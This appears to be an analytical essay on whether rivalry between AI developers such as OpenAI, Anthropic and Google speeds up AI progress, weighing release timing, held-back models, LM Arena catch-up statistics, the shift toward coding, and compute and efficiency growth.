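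OpenAI had already built GPT-5.3-Codex when Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 that day. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) describes how OpenAI had used the model in its own development work, to help with debugging, deployments and test results. The model's skill therefore can't have been a reaction to the launch, but OpenAI could have chosen the hour of its release in response, or moved the date after hearing of Anthropic's plans.

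Chance is unlikely to explain releases this close together, but both companies had the same reason to choose that week. Both were about to advertise during the Super Bowl, the American football final, on Sunday 8 February. A company that wanted viewers to look up a new product had to launch it before then. In an event study that ignored the Super Bowl, the effect of this shared deadline would look like one company reacting to the other.

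The one sign of haste is that OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex without access through its API, the interface that lets other companies build the model into their own software. A developer that had moved a launch forward might well leave API access for later. But GPT-5.3-Codex was also the first model that OpenAI classed as highly capable in cybersecurity, which could have justified a gradual release.

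It isn't clear which company would have been reacting to the other. VentureBeat noted that Opus 4.6 came three days after OpenAI's Codex desktop app, and called the app a direct challenge to Anthropic's coding tool. If app launches count as events, Anthropic becomes the company that responded within days.

### Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5

The American developer Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 eight days after the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, but Anthropic had never lost the lead to Moonshot. Kimi K3 scored 57 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, in third place behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives the scores after Anthropic's launch as 61 for Opus 5, 60 for Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

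Kimi K3 may have put pressure on Anthropic's Opus line, which is one step below Fable. It was roughly as capable as Claude Opus 4.8, the Opus model then on sale, and Taboga reports that it cost 35% less to run on the index's tests. That would have given Anthropic a good reason to replace Opus 4.8 soon.

Anthropic would probably have replaced its Opus model soon anyway, since it released a new one every 60 days on average between Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 5.5 in September 2026. If Anthropic had waited, people could have described a launch by OpenAI or Google as the American response instead. With three developers each making six notable releases a year, there is a 33% chance of at least one release in the eight days after a given date. Taboga also lists Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash among the competitive responses to Kimi K3.

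Eight days is long enough to bring a launch forward or cut a price, but not to train a new Opus. Taboga offers no evidence that Anthropic had planned to launch later. Of the four sequences, this one is the weakest evidence of a reaction of any kind.

A developer that reacted more slowly could have built a model in response. After DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that anyone could download, American companies released their own downloadable models. OpenAI's came out in August 2025, more than six months after R1. That was enough time for R1 to have influenced what OpenAI built, but also for many other things to have done so.

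### The same-day releases of 22 September 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and priced it 20% lower than Opus 5. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI counters* (Riley, 2026) reports that OpenAI followed minutes later with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, at half the price of their predecessors. Inc. Russia reported that OpenAI's release came an hour later.

OpenAI trained Sol and Luna with much the same methods as GPT-6 Astra, which it had begun to release on 3 September, and then tuned the new models for cost. This suggests that OpenAI had planned them as cheaper models in the same family as Astra, its flagship. The comparisons for Sol that Inc. Russia took from OpenAI's announcement also suggest this, because they are with Opus 5, the model that Anthropic had just replaced. If OpenAI had tested Sol against Opus 5.5 that morning, it would presumably have mentioned the result, unless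 Sol had lost.

Price is the one important feature that OpenAI could have changed at the last minute, for example after seeing a rival cut its price by 20%. But both companies attributed their lower costs to technical improvements, including better caching, which lets a model reuse text it has already processed. OpenAI reported that better caching had more than halved the share of text its models had to process again, so a large price cut may have been possible without any pressure from Anthropic.

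OpenAI came second in both February and September. If the order were random, that would happen a quarter of the time, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI waits for Anthropic. Whether the pattern continues will be a better test, but some later launches won't count because they had already been promised. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna as Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5* reports that Anthropic had promised Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 for the coming weeks. A rival's launch in the meantime could have affected their exact dates, but not Anthropic's decision to release them.

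### Do labs keep finished models in reserve?

In all four cases, the later model must have been at least mostly complete when the earlier one came out. Some commentators go further and suggest that labs keep trained models in reserve until a competitor overtakes them. Taboga thinks the sequence of the Kimi K3 and Opus 5 releases fits this strategy, but he says no public evidence confirms it.

Ordinary testing could also explain this. Suppose a lab releases a model every two months and spends three months on testing and preparation after training ends. At any moment, it will have one or two trained but unreleased models. When a rival launches something, one of these models is likely to come out within weeks, and it will look as though the lab had held it back to respond. The reserve hypothesis also requires that the lab could have released the model earlier and chose not to because the lab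 was still ahead.

Altman's memo, which is public only through news reports, is the closest thing available to an internal document on this question. It is good evidence that OpenAI had an unreleased model that beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests. But customers were still testing GPT-5.2, and OpenAI planned to release it within days, so the memo is not evidence that OpenAI decided to hold back a finished product.

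An older example of an unreleased model is Google's chatbot in 2022. In an interview that Goldman quotes, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the chatbot still had many problems when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched it a few months later. By his account, Google was waiting to improve the chatbot, not waiting for a competitor to release one.

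Leaks from late 2026 are equally ambiguous. *OpenAI、Claude新旗舰同日曝光* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news article, appeared days after Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place. It describes a customer's bill on which GPT-6.2 Astra, an unannounced OpenAI model, accounted for 19.8% of the usage. Others had found the name Claude Mythos 5.5 in Anthropic's published code. If the leaks were genuine, at least OpenAI had a working successor very soon after Google's launch, which could have been in reserve or in its final tests.

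Such leaks also complicate the event study, because a company may learn of a rival's launch before it happens. The software company Box tested GPT-5.2 for OpenAI and, the following year, Opus 5.5 for Anthropic. Even if testers like Box reveal nothing, a competitor can learn of a launch from names in bills and public code. It might then launch first to spoil the rival's announcement, and a study covering only the days after each release would miss this.

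A reserve would also lose its value quickly. At the ECI's recent rate of growth, a model held back for two months loses 2.5 points relative to the frontier, which is more than the median winning margin of 2.0 points. A model held back for long would often no longer win. When Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026, OpenAI needed about twelve weeks to regain it. Safety checks may have caused some of that delay, but the delay is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having a better model ready for immediate release.

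### Records that would settle it

The most useful record would be each developer's internal launch plan, with the date of every revision and the reason for it. Suppose that on the day before a rival's launch, a developer's plan lists a release date of 19 December, but the developer then releases the model on 11 December. The model could have come out eight days early because testing went well, so we would need many such cases, and we would have to check whether developers move releases earlier more often after a rival's launch than at other times.

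We would need a developer's training plans and saved versions of its model from before and after a rival's launch to tell whether the launch led the developer to improve the model. If the developer did an extra month of post-training after the launch and the model improved by three points, we would then check whether that month was already in the plan.

Testing the reserve hypothesis requires two dates for each model: when training ended and when the model passed its last required test. If labs hold models back, the wait between the final test and release should be longer when a lab is ahead, and should tend to end soon after a rival overtakes that lab. If the wait is equally short whether the lab is ahead or behind, labs are holding back few models, if any.

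Companies are unlikely to publish their launch plans, but a court could order them to hand over the documents, and lawyers could question executives under oath. People outside the companies already know some of the dates. OpenAI described its plans for GPT-5.6 to the US government before the launch, and METR and other outside organisations tested Opus 5.5 before its release. If testers published the date they received each model, we would at least know that a working version existed by then.

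## Testing whether rivalry moves effort into coding

A developer can't rebuild its model within days of a rival's launch, but it can decide what its next model should be good at. If rivalry influences that choice, developers should improve most in the skills where their rivals are furthest ahead. Raman and colleagues looked for this pattern on LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same request and vote for the better one.

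### Catching up on LM Arena

The study covers 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. LM Arena turns the votes into Elo ratings. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons, and one rated 10 points above should win 51.4%. Each model has a separate rating for each category of request, and Raman and colleagues used eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing.

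Whenever a new model became a developer's best, they recorded two numbers in each category: how far the old model had trailed the best rival, and how much higher the new model scored than the old one. Twelve developers had released enough models to include, which gave 106 releases and 848 pairs of numbers. The researchers then fitted the equation

gain = a + b + β × gap + chance variation

Here a is the developer's usual gain in the category, and b is the extra gain that developers generally made in that category that quarter. Economists call a and b fixed effects. Suppose a developer usually gains 20 points in coding with each new model, and a new training method gives everyone 10 points more than usual this quarter. The fixed effects then account for 30 points, and only a gain above or below 30 affects the estimate of β. A developer's consistently fast improvement in coding therefore can't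 be mistaken for catching up.

The estimate of β was 0.48, with a standard error of 0.12, so a gap 10 points larger went with 4.8 points more improvement. The relationship was positive for ten of the twelve developers. It hardly changed when Raman and colleagues measured the gap to the second-best rival instead of the best.

We would expect this if developers moved effort to wherever a rival was ahead. But the figure pools all eight categories, so catching up in creative writing counts as much as catching up in coding. Weak categories also tend to recover for reasons unrelated to rivals.

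### Why weak categories recover anyway

Suppose two developers each have a model whose true coding rating is 1400, and the best rival model is rated 1420. By chance, voters rate one developer's model slightly too low and the other's slightly too high. Both developers then release new models that are exactly as good as the old ones, and this time the votes are accurate.

| | Old rating | Gap to rival | New rating | Gain |
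|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlucky developer | 1390 | 30 | 1400 | 10 |
| Lucky developer | 1410 | 10 | 1400 | −10 |

A gap that is 20 points larger goes with 20 points more apparent improvement, so β is 1 even though neither developer improved. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Raman and colleagues tested how much of their result noise in the votes could explain. They randomly split 116,257 comparisons from LM Arena in half and calculated each model's rating separately from each half. The models were the same in both halves, so any apparent catching up from one half to the other had to be noise. This gave a β of 0.099, about a fifth of the main estimate of 0.48. The data covered only four months of 2025 and three of the eight categories, but the noise seems too small to explain the main result. The main estimate already includes a correction for this noise, which lowered it only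 from 0.487 to 0.48.

But the check can't detect luck in the training itself. A developer may choose its training data badly and produce a model that really is worse at mathematics than its models usually are. If it doesn't repeat the mistake, its next model will return to the usual level, whatever its rivals do. The table would look the same if the unlucky model's true rating had been 1390.

Another of the study's results fits this explanation. When Raman and colleagues also allowed for how much each release improved overall, β rose to 0.949, which means that almost all of an unusual weakness in one category disappeared by the next release. This would happen if a developer set out to repair every weak category, but also if the weaknesses were accidental.

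The fixed effects also make it hard to separate a rival's strength from the developer's own weakness. In any one quarter, most developers face the same best rival in coding, so the term b absorbs most of the variation in that rival's strength, and the remaining gap mainly reflects the developer's weakness. Raman and colleagues therefore predicted each new model's rating from the old model's rating and the best rival's, without a separate effect for each category in each quarter. A rival 10 points stronger was associated with a new model 0.8 points weaker, whereas the new model should have been stronger if rivalry spurred developers on. The standard error was 1.2 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.1 points weaker to 1.5 points stronger. A large positive effect is unlikely, but a small one is possible.

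This result is weaker evidence against the rivalry explanation than it looks, because the study measured the rival's rating just before the new model took over. If the rival had jumped ahead three weeks earlier, the developer could have changed little except some post-training. The rival's rating from six or twelve months before would be a fairer measure.

Raman and colleagues suggest diminishing returns as one possible reason for the catching up, since a weak skill is often easier to improve than a strong one. They also say their results don't establish a cause, because competition and model development evolve together. A developer without rivals would also have reasons to work on its model's worst skill first. Rivalry may therefore have redirected effort, but we would expect to see most of the study's evidence even if developers ignored each other.

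Developers also have not all converged on the same skills. In 29 of 104 developer-category pairs, the developer was either stronger in every quarter than its overall level would suggest or weaker in every quarter. For example, Google's and Meta's models tended to be relatively good at creative writing and relatively weak at coding.

### OpenAI's turn to coding

Company decisions are more direct evidence of where effort goes, and the best-documented case is OpenAI's. Mint's *How OpenAI lost its AI crown*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report from around the start of August 2026, traces this case back to autumn 2024, when OpenAI's first reasoning models were good at the kind of coding problems set in high-school competitions. A few months later, Anthropic announced that it had built Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the work businesses actually do.

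OpenAI introduced its coding tool Codex in May 2025, but large numbers of software engineers chose Claude Code, Anthropic's competing tool. Many found Codex slow and clumsy. OpenAI made it more like Claude Code and created a team called "coding ninja" to make sure customers would find new models useful. In December it released GPT-5.2, which focused on coding and other professional work, after executives overruled employees who wanted more time to improve it.

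OpenAI's shift toward coding became public in March 2026, when Fidji Simo, then in charge of applications, warned staff not to be "distracted by side quests". According to Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*, Altman and the research chief, Mark Chen, were already identifying lower-priority work. The Decoder, which also drew on the Wall Street Journal, named Anthropic's rise as the immediate trigger. Around the same time, an OpenAI employee complained in a written question to management that Anthropic kept setting the direction "and we are reacting".

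These accounts are good evidence that OpenAI's managers wanted to move effort into coding and had Anthropic in mind. They are weaker evidence of how much effort moved, because they include no figures for staff or computing power. A manager may also mention a successful rival mainly to motivate employees. And OpenAI didn't give up everything else. Simo announced the purchase of a talk show, TBPN, the month after her warning about side quests, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026).

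### Customers' money and the push of a rival

OpenAI could have turned to coding even without Anthropic, because customers were spending money on it. Tech Brew's *OpenAI’s new main quest is an old one* (2026) interpreted the March announcement as a sign of where the real money in AI was.

Whether a rival makes a difference depends on how much money new customers would bring in. Suppose a better coding tool costs $2 billion to develop. It would bring in $1 billion from new customers and, if there is a rival, another $2 billion from customers who switch. A lone developer would lose $1 billion by building it, whereas a developer with a rival would make $1 billion, so the tool would be built only if there were a rival. But if new customers were worth $5 billion, a lone developer would build it too, and having a rival would not affect the decision.

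The coding market in 2026 resembled the second case. In the spring, demand for Claude Code was so strong that Anthropic had frequent outages and ran short of computing power, according to a later article in Mint. That demand alone gave developers a strong financial reason to work on coding.

Anthropic also influenced OpenAI by showing how much companies would pay for coding tools. OpenAI had bet on ChatGPT subscriptions and might otherwise have taken longer to find this out. But learning from another company's discovery is different from responding to competitive pressure.

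Customers' money can't explain everything OpenAI did. According to unnamed people familiar with the matter, when OpenAI heard that Anthropic was negotiating with Cerebras, whose chips process coding tasks quickly, it rushed to sign its own deal with the company, partly to shut Anthropic out. If this is true, it is a clear reaction to a rival. It isn't clear that the deal improved anyone's models, since it may only have given OpenAI chips that Anthropic would otherwise have got.

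Price cuts are also hard to explain without a rival. The Information's *Anthropic's Margin is OpenAI's Opportunity* describes OpenAI's attempts to undercut Anthropic. At Rippling, a software company with hundreds of engineers, Anthropic's models did 57% of the coding work in May and OpenAI's did 16%, but the positions have since reversed. Customers who switch this easily give both developers a reason to improve, but they also reward the developer that charges less for the same capability.

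### Comparing coding with other skills

A stronger test would compare progress in coding with progress in less contested skills, before and after coding became the main market developers competed for. May 2025, when OpenAI launched Codex to compete with Claude Code, is a reasonable dividing line, as long as researchers choose it before looking at the scores. The numbers below are invented.

| Skill | Points gained per year before | Points gained per year after | Change |
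|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 10 | 18 | +8 |
| Creative writing | 10 | 12 | +2 |

Subtracting one change from the other removes the effect of anything that sped up both skills equally, such as more computing power. The remaining six points a year are the extra acceleration in coding.

Spillovers make this figure hard to interpret. Suppose extra effort raises coding by E points, a share s of that gain carries over to the other skill, and the other skill loses d points because people and computing power have left it. The measured difference is

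E − (sE − d) = (1 − s)E + d

If coding gains six points and half of that gain carries over to the other skill, the test shows a difference of only three points. The difference would be the same if coding had gained nothing and the other skill had lost three points. Researchers therefore need to report how each skill changed, as well as the difference between them.

We don't know how large s is. Epoch AI compared how 15 benchmarks rank AI models. The median correlation between two rankings was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 for benchmarks in different fields, where 1 would mean an identical order. So models that are good at mathematics tend to be good at coding too. Part of the correlation comes from models improving over time, since a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at almost everything.

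Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also describes two possible causes of high correlations. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it helps with every task. In a "contingent" world, each skill needs separate work, and scores rise together because developers work on everything at once. Only the deep world involves spillovers, but the correlations would look much the same in both.

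Training experiments can separate the two. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, reports that training a model on mathematics raised its score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, by 24.4 points, although the training material contained almost no programming. Training on general conversation raised it by 23.8 points. Models with nearly the same accuracy on problems with a checkable answer had scores between 29.9 and 61.2 on one benchmark of open-ended tasks.

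Gains may spill over less from coding to mathematics than the other way around. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), researchers trained small models to pick the best of several proposed solutions. Practice on mathematics made the models better at picking code solutions, but practice on code helped little with mathematics. If the same is true of frontier models, effort that moves into coding won't improve their mathematics much.

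Creative writing is a useful comparison because it probably gains little from work on coding, but it lacks coding's automatic checks, such as running a program to see whether it works. Reinforcement learning works best with such checks, so coding might improve faster than writing even if no developer had a rival. Mathematics is a better comparison on this point because its answers can be checked and it is less commercially valuable, though developers do compete on mathematics scores. If progress speeds up more in coding than in writing, but no more than in mathematics, better training methods are the more likely explanation. If it speeds up more in coding than in both, money or rivalry probably plays a part.

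To separate the effect of rivalry from that of customers' money, we would also have to compare developers that could win the same new customers but had different amounts to lose. After Claude Code became popular, a developer with many coding customers had more to lose to Anthropic than one with hardly any. If the two had similar resources, faster coding gains at the first would suggest that rivalry sped up its progress.

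### What the available comparisons found

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the closest thing to this test so far. Epoch AI fitted several trends to four measures of capability and checked which best predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the ECI, METR's measure of the length of tasks models can complete, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best fit had separate trends for reasoning models and other models, and reasoning models improved two to three times as fast after an initial jump.

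The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It also involves writing code, but models get only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have concentrated on in recent training. Only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change.

These results give little support to the idea that competition for coding customers caused the acceleration. Progress in mathematics sped up as well, although mathematics was never the main commercial goal. The acceleration also seems to have begun with the first reasoning models in 2024, months before Claude Code's success changed OpenAI's plans. Epoch AI points out that developers have targeted both programming and mathematics and that computers can check answers in both, so its data can't show whether targeting or checkability mattered more.

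Epoch AI also publishes versions of the ECI for software engineering and mathematics, but they can't be used for the before-and-after comparison. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method makes both rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they wouldn't show a faster trend in coding. They can still show whether one developer's models are becoming better at coding relative to their other skills.

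Anthropic's models have long had this profile. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude did better in software engineering than their general score would suggest. Anthropic therefore emphasized coding well before OpenAI turned to it, and can't have been responding to that move. The weakness in mathematics may be fading, since the math scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general scores.

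The same calculation for OpenAI's models from before and after March 2026 would be a useful test of its turn to coding. GPT-6 Astra still trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering that September, but six months may have been too short for new priorities to affect the whole model, and OpenAI could already have narrowed a wider gap.

### What the extra coding effort costs

EMARKETER's *OpenAI shifts product focus to business, productivity tools* named OpenAI's web browser, Atlas, as a project the company might scale back as it narrowed its focus. Anthropic had made a similar choice earlier by staying out of audio, image and video generation. Giving up a browser has little effect on model capability, but moving researchers away from vision, science or writing could reduce it a lot.

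Suppose progress in a skill grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, as research progress does with computing power in Gan's model. A developer with 100 units of effort moves 30 of them from other skills into coding.

| Effort on coding and on other skills | Coding gain | Gain in other skills | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 80 and 20 | 8.9 | 4.5 | 13.4 |

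Coding improves 26% faster, but total progress falls by 5%. Anyone following only coding scores would conclude that AI was speeding up. Moving effort into coding would raise total progress only if more than 39% of the coding gains carried over to other skills, assuming nothing carried over in the opposite direction. The share could easily be that high in Epoch AI's "deep" world, but it would be close to zero in its "contingent" world.

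Developers use coding, unlike most other skills, to build the next model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. Better coding models could therefore make research on every skill more productive. In the example, an 11% rise in the productivity of all the developer's effort would make up for the lost progress.

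## Separating rivalry from more compute and better methods

Models would improve without rivalry, because chips get cheaper and researchers find better methods. To judge what rivalry adds, we need to know how fast compute and algorithmic efficiency grow, and how much of that growth is due to rivalry.

### How fast compute and efficiency grow

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six times, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 each dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance every year. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, so higher spending and better chips account for roughly all of the growth. Rivals could influence how much a developer spends, but they have little influence on how good the chips are.

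Part of the extra spending goes on longer training runs. Epoch AI estimates that runs have become 1.4 times longer each year, and expects this growth to end around 2027, when runs reach about nine months and longer ones stop making economic sense. Rivalry may even have slowed this growth, since a developer in a hurry has a reason to end a run early.

Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure. Researchers infer it, for example by asking how much less compute a new model needs to match an old one, and the answer depends on the test they use. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from 2026, guesses that algorithmic progress makes up perhaps 60% or 80% of all AI progress. Suppose compute supplies the rest and we measure both on a logarithmic scale. If compute grows fivefold a year, a 60% share means that efficiency grows about elevenfold a year, and an 80% share means 625-fold. The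 example below assumes that efficiency grows threefold a year, which would make the algorithmic share 41%.

Better methods can outweigh more compute for a while. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 came out a little over five months after GPT-4.5 and still scored 12 points higher on the ECI.

### Why progress sped up in 2024

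The best score on the ECI rose by about eight points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI. Faster growth in compute can't explain the speedup, since training compute grew at about the same rate before and after. Growth in AI chip sales, measured in computing power, slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since.

Epoch AI's April 2026 study found an acceleration on three of its four measures. To identify the kind of change, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. A flexible curve can fit past scores well and still predict badly, so Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data only and checked its predictions for the next six months. It then added one more observation and repeated the test. Separate lines for reasoning models (which work through a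 problem at length before answering) and other models predicted best, but several steadily accelerating curves came close, so Epoch AI couldn't determine an exact growth rate.

The study also tested whether more frequent releases had made progress look faster. It still found the acceleration after drawing a straight line between each record and the next, which kept periods with many releases from counting for more than periods with few.

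Releasing models earlier couldn't have produced an acceleration this large. An extra seven points a year adds up to 14 points in two years, or 21 months of progress at the old pace. Developers would have needed finished models 21 months ahead of their public ones in early 2024, and would have had to close that entire gap since.

The dates fit reasoning models less well. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, five months after the ECI sped up. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes this as a sign of a broader shift that included more investment in reinforcement learning. But reasoning models alone might also produce a break in April. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above its line for other models and rises about eight points a year faster. If we extend both lines backwards, they cross in February 2024. A method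 that fits one unbroken line with a single bend can therefore place the bend months before the jump.

The term "reasoning models" covers several changes. Developers began to use more reinforcement learning and more compute for each answer in the same few months, and Epoch AI's study can't separate the effects of these changes.

### Did rivalry spread the new method?

Other companies followed OpenAI within months. The scores and dates below come from Epoch AI.

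| Reasoning model | Company | Days after o1-mini | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 0 | 136.6 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 96 | 142.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 | 139.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, January version | Google | 131 | 136.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 165 | 141.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 200 | 144.6 |

Rivalry probably made these companies hurry, though they may have been working on reasoning before OpenAI's announcement. A laboratory without commercial rivals would also have wanted OpenAI's method, because it worked. If OpenAI had belonged to a scientific community that published everything, others could have adopted the method even sooner.

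The spread also mattered less for the frontier than it appears to. If we remove every other company from Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's records still rise from 136.6 in September 2024 to 161.7 in April 2026, or 15.6 points a year. The followers caught up, but OpenAI could have moved the frontier at that pace by itself if it had worked as hard and had the same ideas without them. Rivalry could still have mattered earlier by leading OpenAI to invest in reasoning, but no public evidence shows whether it did.

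### A later acceleration inside Anthropic

Anthropic let METR examine its internal data between August and October 2026. METR found that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as "confident" that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research but considers that number very uncertain.

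If METR is right, much of the recent acceleration has a cause that would exist without rivals, because a lone developer could also use its models to write code and run experiments. But it might do so less eagerly or build weaker coding models, in which case rivalry would explain some of the acceleration.

The finding has weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make 2026 look fast by comparison. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest model made them 12 times as productive, but METR regards these polls as very weak evidence.

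Public scores offer only a partial check, since METR's figure includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. Up to June 2026, the public frontier rose linearly by 14 points a year. Extending that trend to early November gives about 168, six points below the record that Claude Fable 5.2 set that month. The gap is near the edge of Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval, so it may reflect the start of a faster trend or just one unusually good model.

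### How much could rivalry add through compute?

The growth rates in this example are hypothetical. Compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows fifteenfold, and the ECI rises by 15 points. Since log₁₀ 15 is 1.176, each tenfold rise in effective compute yields

15 / 1.176 ≈ 12.8 points

Now suppose that compute would have grown only threefold a year without rivals. With chips improving by 49% a year, this means that spending would have doubled every year instead of more than tripling. Effective compute would have grown ninefold, and the index would have risen by

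12.8 × log₁₀ 9 ≈ 12.2 points

Rivalry then supplies 2.8 of the 15 points, or about 19% of the pace.

Rivalry works only through compute in this example, so a regression that held compute fixed would report an effect of zero.

The 19% figure also depends on the assumption that efficiency would still triple every year. Researchers need compute to test new methods, so slower growth in compute should slow efficiency gains too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this link and concludes that METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that models can complete, grows in proportion to the growth of compute. If the ECI behaves the same way, rivalry's share in the example rises from 19% to 32%.

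The last two columns give rivalry's share of the pace under other assumptions.

| Yearly growth in compute without rivals | Yearly growth in spending this implies | Efficiency still triples | Efficiency slows along with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 4.0 times | −7% | −11% |
| 5 times | 3.4 times | 0% | 0% |
| 4 times | 2.7 times | 8% | 14% |
| 3 times | 2.0 times | 19% | 32% |
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 34% | 57% |
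| 1.5 times | none | 44% | 75% |

In the top row, a lone developer collects the revenue its rivals would have earned and spends more on compute than the competing labs do. Rivalry slows progress in this case.

The answer depends mostly on how much compute would have grown without rivals (the first column), which nobody can observe. Uncertainty about efficiency matters less. If compute would have tripled without rivals and rivalry doesn't affect efficiency, rivalry's share is 22% when efficiency doubles every year and 13% when it grows tenfold.

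A more basic problem with the example is that its rate of 12.8 points for each tenfold rise isn't constant. At that rate, fivefold annual growth in compute would add 8.9 points a year even if methods never improved. But the index gained only about eight points a year before April 2024, although methods were certainly improving then. It must have gained fewer points for each tenfold rise in that period, and the rate could change again.

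### Do companies invest because of their rivals?

On an earnings call in July 2024, Sundar Pichai told investors that for Google the risk of underinvesting in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. He argued that spare data centres would remain useful for other purposes. Rivalry is probably part of the reason for his view, since a company that runs short of capacity loses more if its customers can go elsewhere. But a monopolist that expected demand to grow quickly could have said the same.

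The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 ought to be a good test. R1 brought a new competitor close to the frontier, which should have raised spending if developers invest to stay ahead. It also suggested that good models needed fewer chips than people had thought, a reason to spend less. The large American companies went ahead with big increases. Four days after R1 came out, Meta announced capital spending of $60 billion to $65 billion for 2025, and on 4 February Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced about $75 billion.

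These plans are weak evidence of a reaction to DeepSeek. Companies of this size prepare their budgets over months, and Microsoft had announced its plan to spend about $80 billion on 3 January, before R1 was released. We can conclude only that R1 didn't lead the companies to cut back. Any reaction would take longer to show up in computing capacity, because a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build.

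Spending has kept growing since. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI puts industry-wide capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year.

Rising demand could explain most of this. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate of eight times a year. Training costs rose 3.5 times a year, so revenue alone grew about fast enough to pay for them. Epoch AI also found that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the computing capacity to supply it, and attributes Anthropic's recent compute purchases to demand for Anthropic's models.

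Demand and rivalry are hard to separate because each affects the other. Competition lowers prices, which brings in customers, and a growing market attracts competitors. When all the developers increase their spending in the same year, they may be reacting to one another or to the same growth in demand and cheaper chips.

SpaceX's behaviour fits the demand explanation better than the rivalry one. SpaceX develops the Grok models through its AI division, but it also rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. A company that cared mainly about beating these developers would be unlikely to rent them capacity that could help them train better models, unless it needed the money or had more chips than it could use.

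When rivalry makes a developer order more chips, total chip production may rise by less. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, far faster than the chip industry's output. Leading developers could grow this fast because other users still held most of the world's AI compute. Rivalry may therefore have sped up frontier training by taking chips from less demanding uses. Once the leading labs use most of the supply, one lab's compute can grow faster than the industry's output only if another lab's share shrinks.

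To isolate how developers react to rivals, we would need a change in a rival's strength unrelated to demand. For example, a local dispute over electricity might delay one developer's data centre by a year. If the other developers then reduced their orders while customer demand stayed the same, rivalry would be the likely reason.

### What rivalry can slow down

Competing labs divide the available chips among themselves. Epoch AI measures their compute in H100 equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of an Nvidia H100 chip. These are its median estimates for December 2025.

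| Developer | Compute, in millions of H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 |

Together the five had 6.1 million, or 3.5 times as much as OpenAI. If a single developer had all of it and, like OpenAI, used about half for research and training and half for customers, it could train with 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI. At the hypothetical rate of 12.8 points for each tenfold rise in compute, that is worth seven points, or between five and six months of progress. The developer would gain this only once, and would then improve at the same rate as before unless its research also became more productive. Some of the chips might also not have been made if five companies hadn't ordered them.

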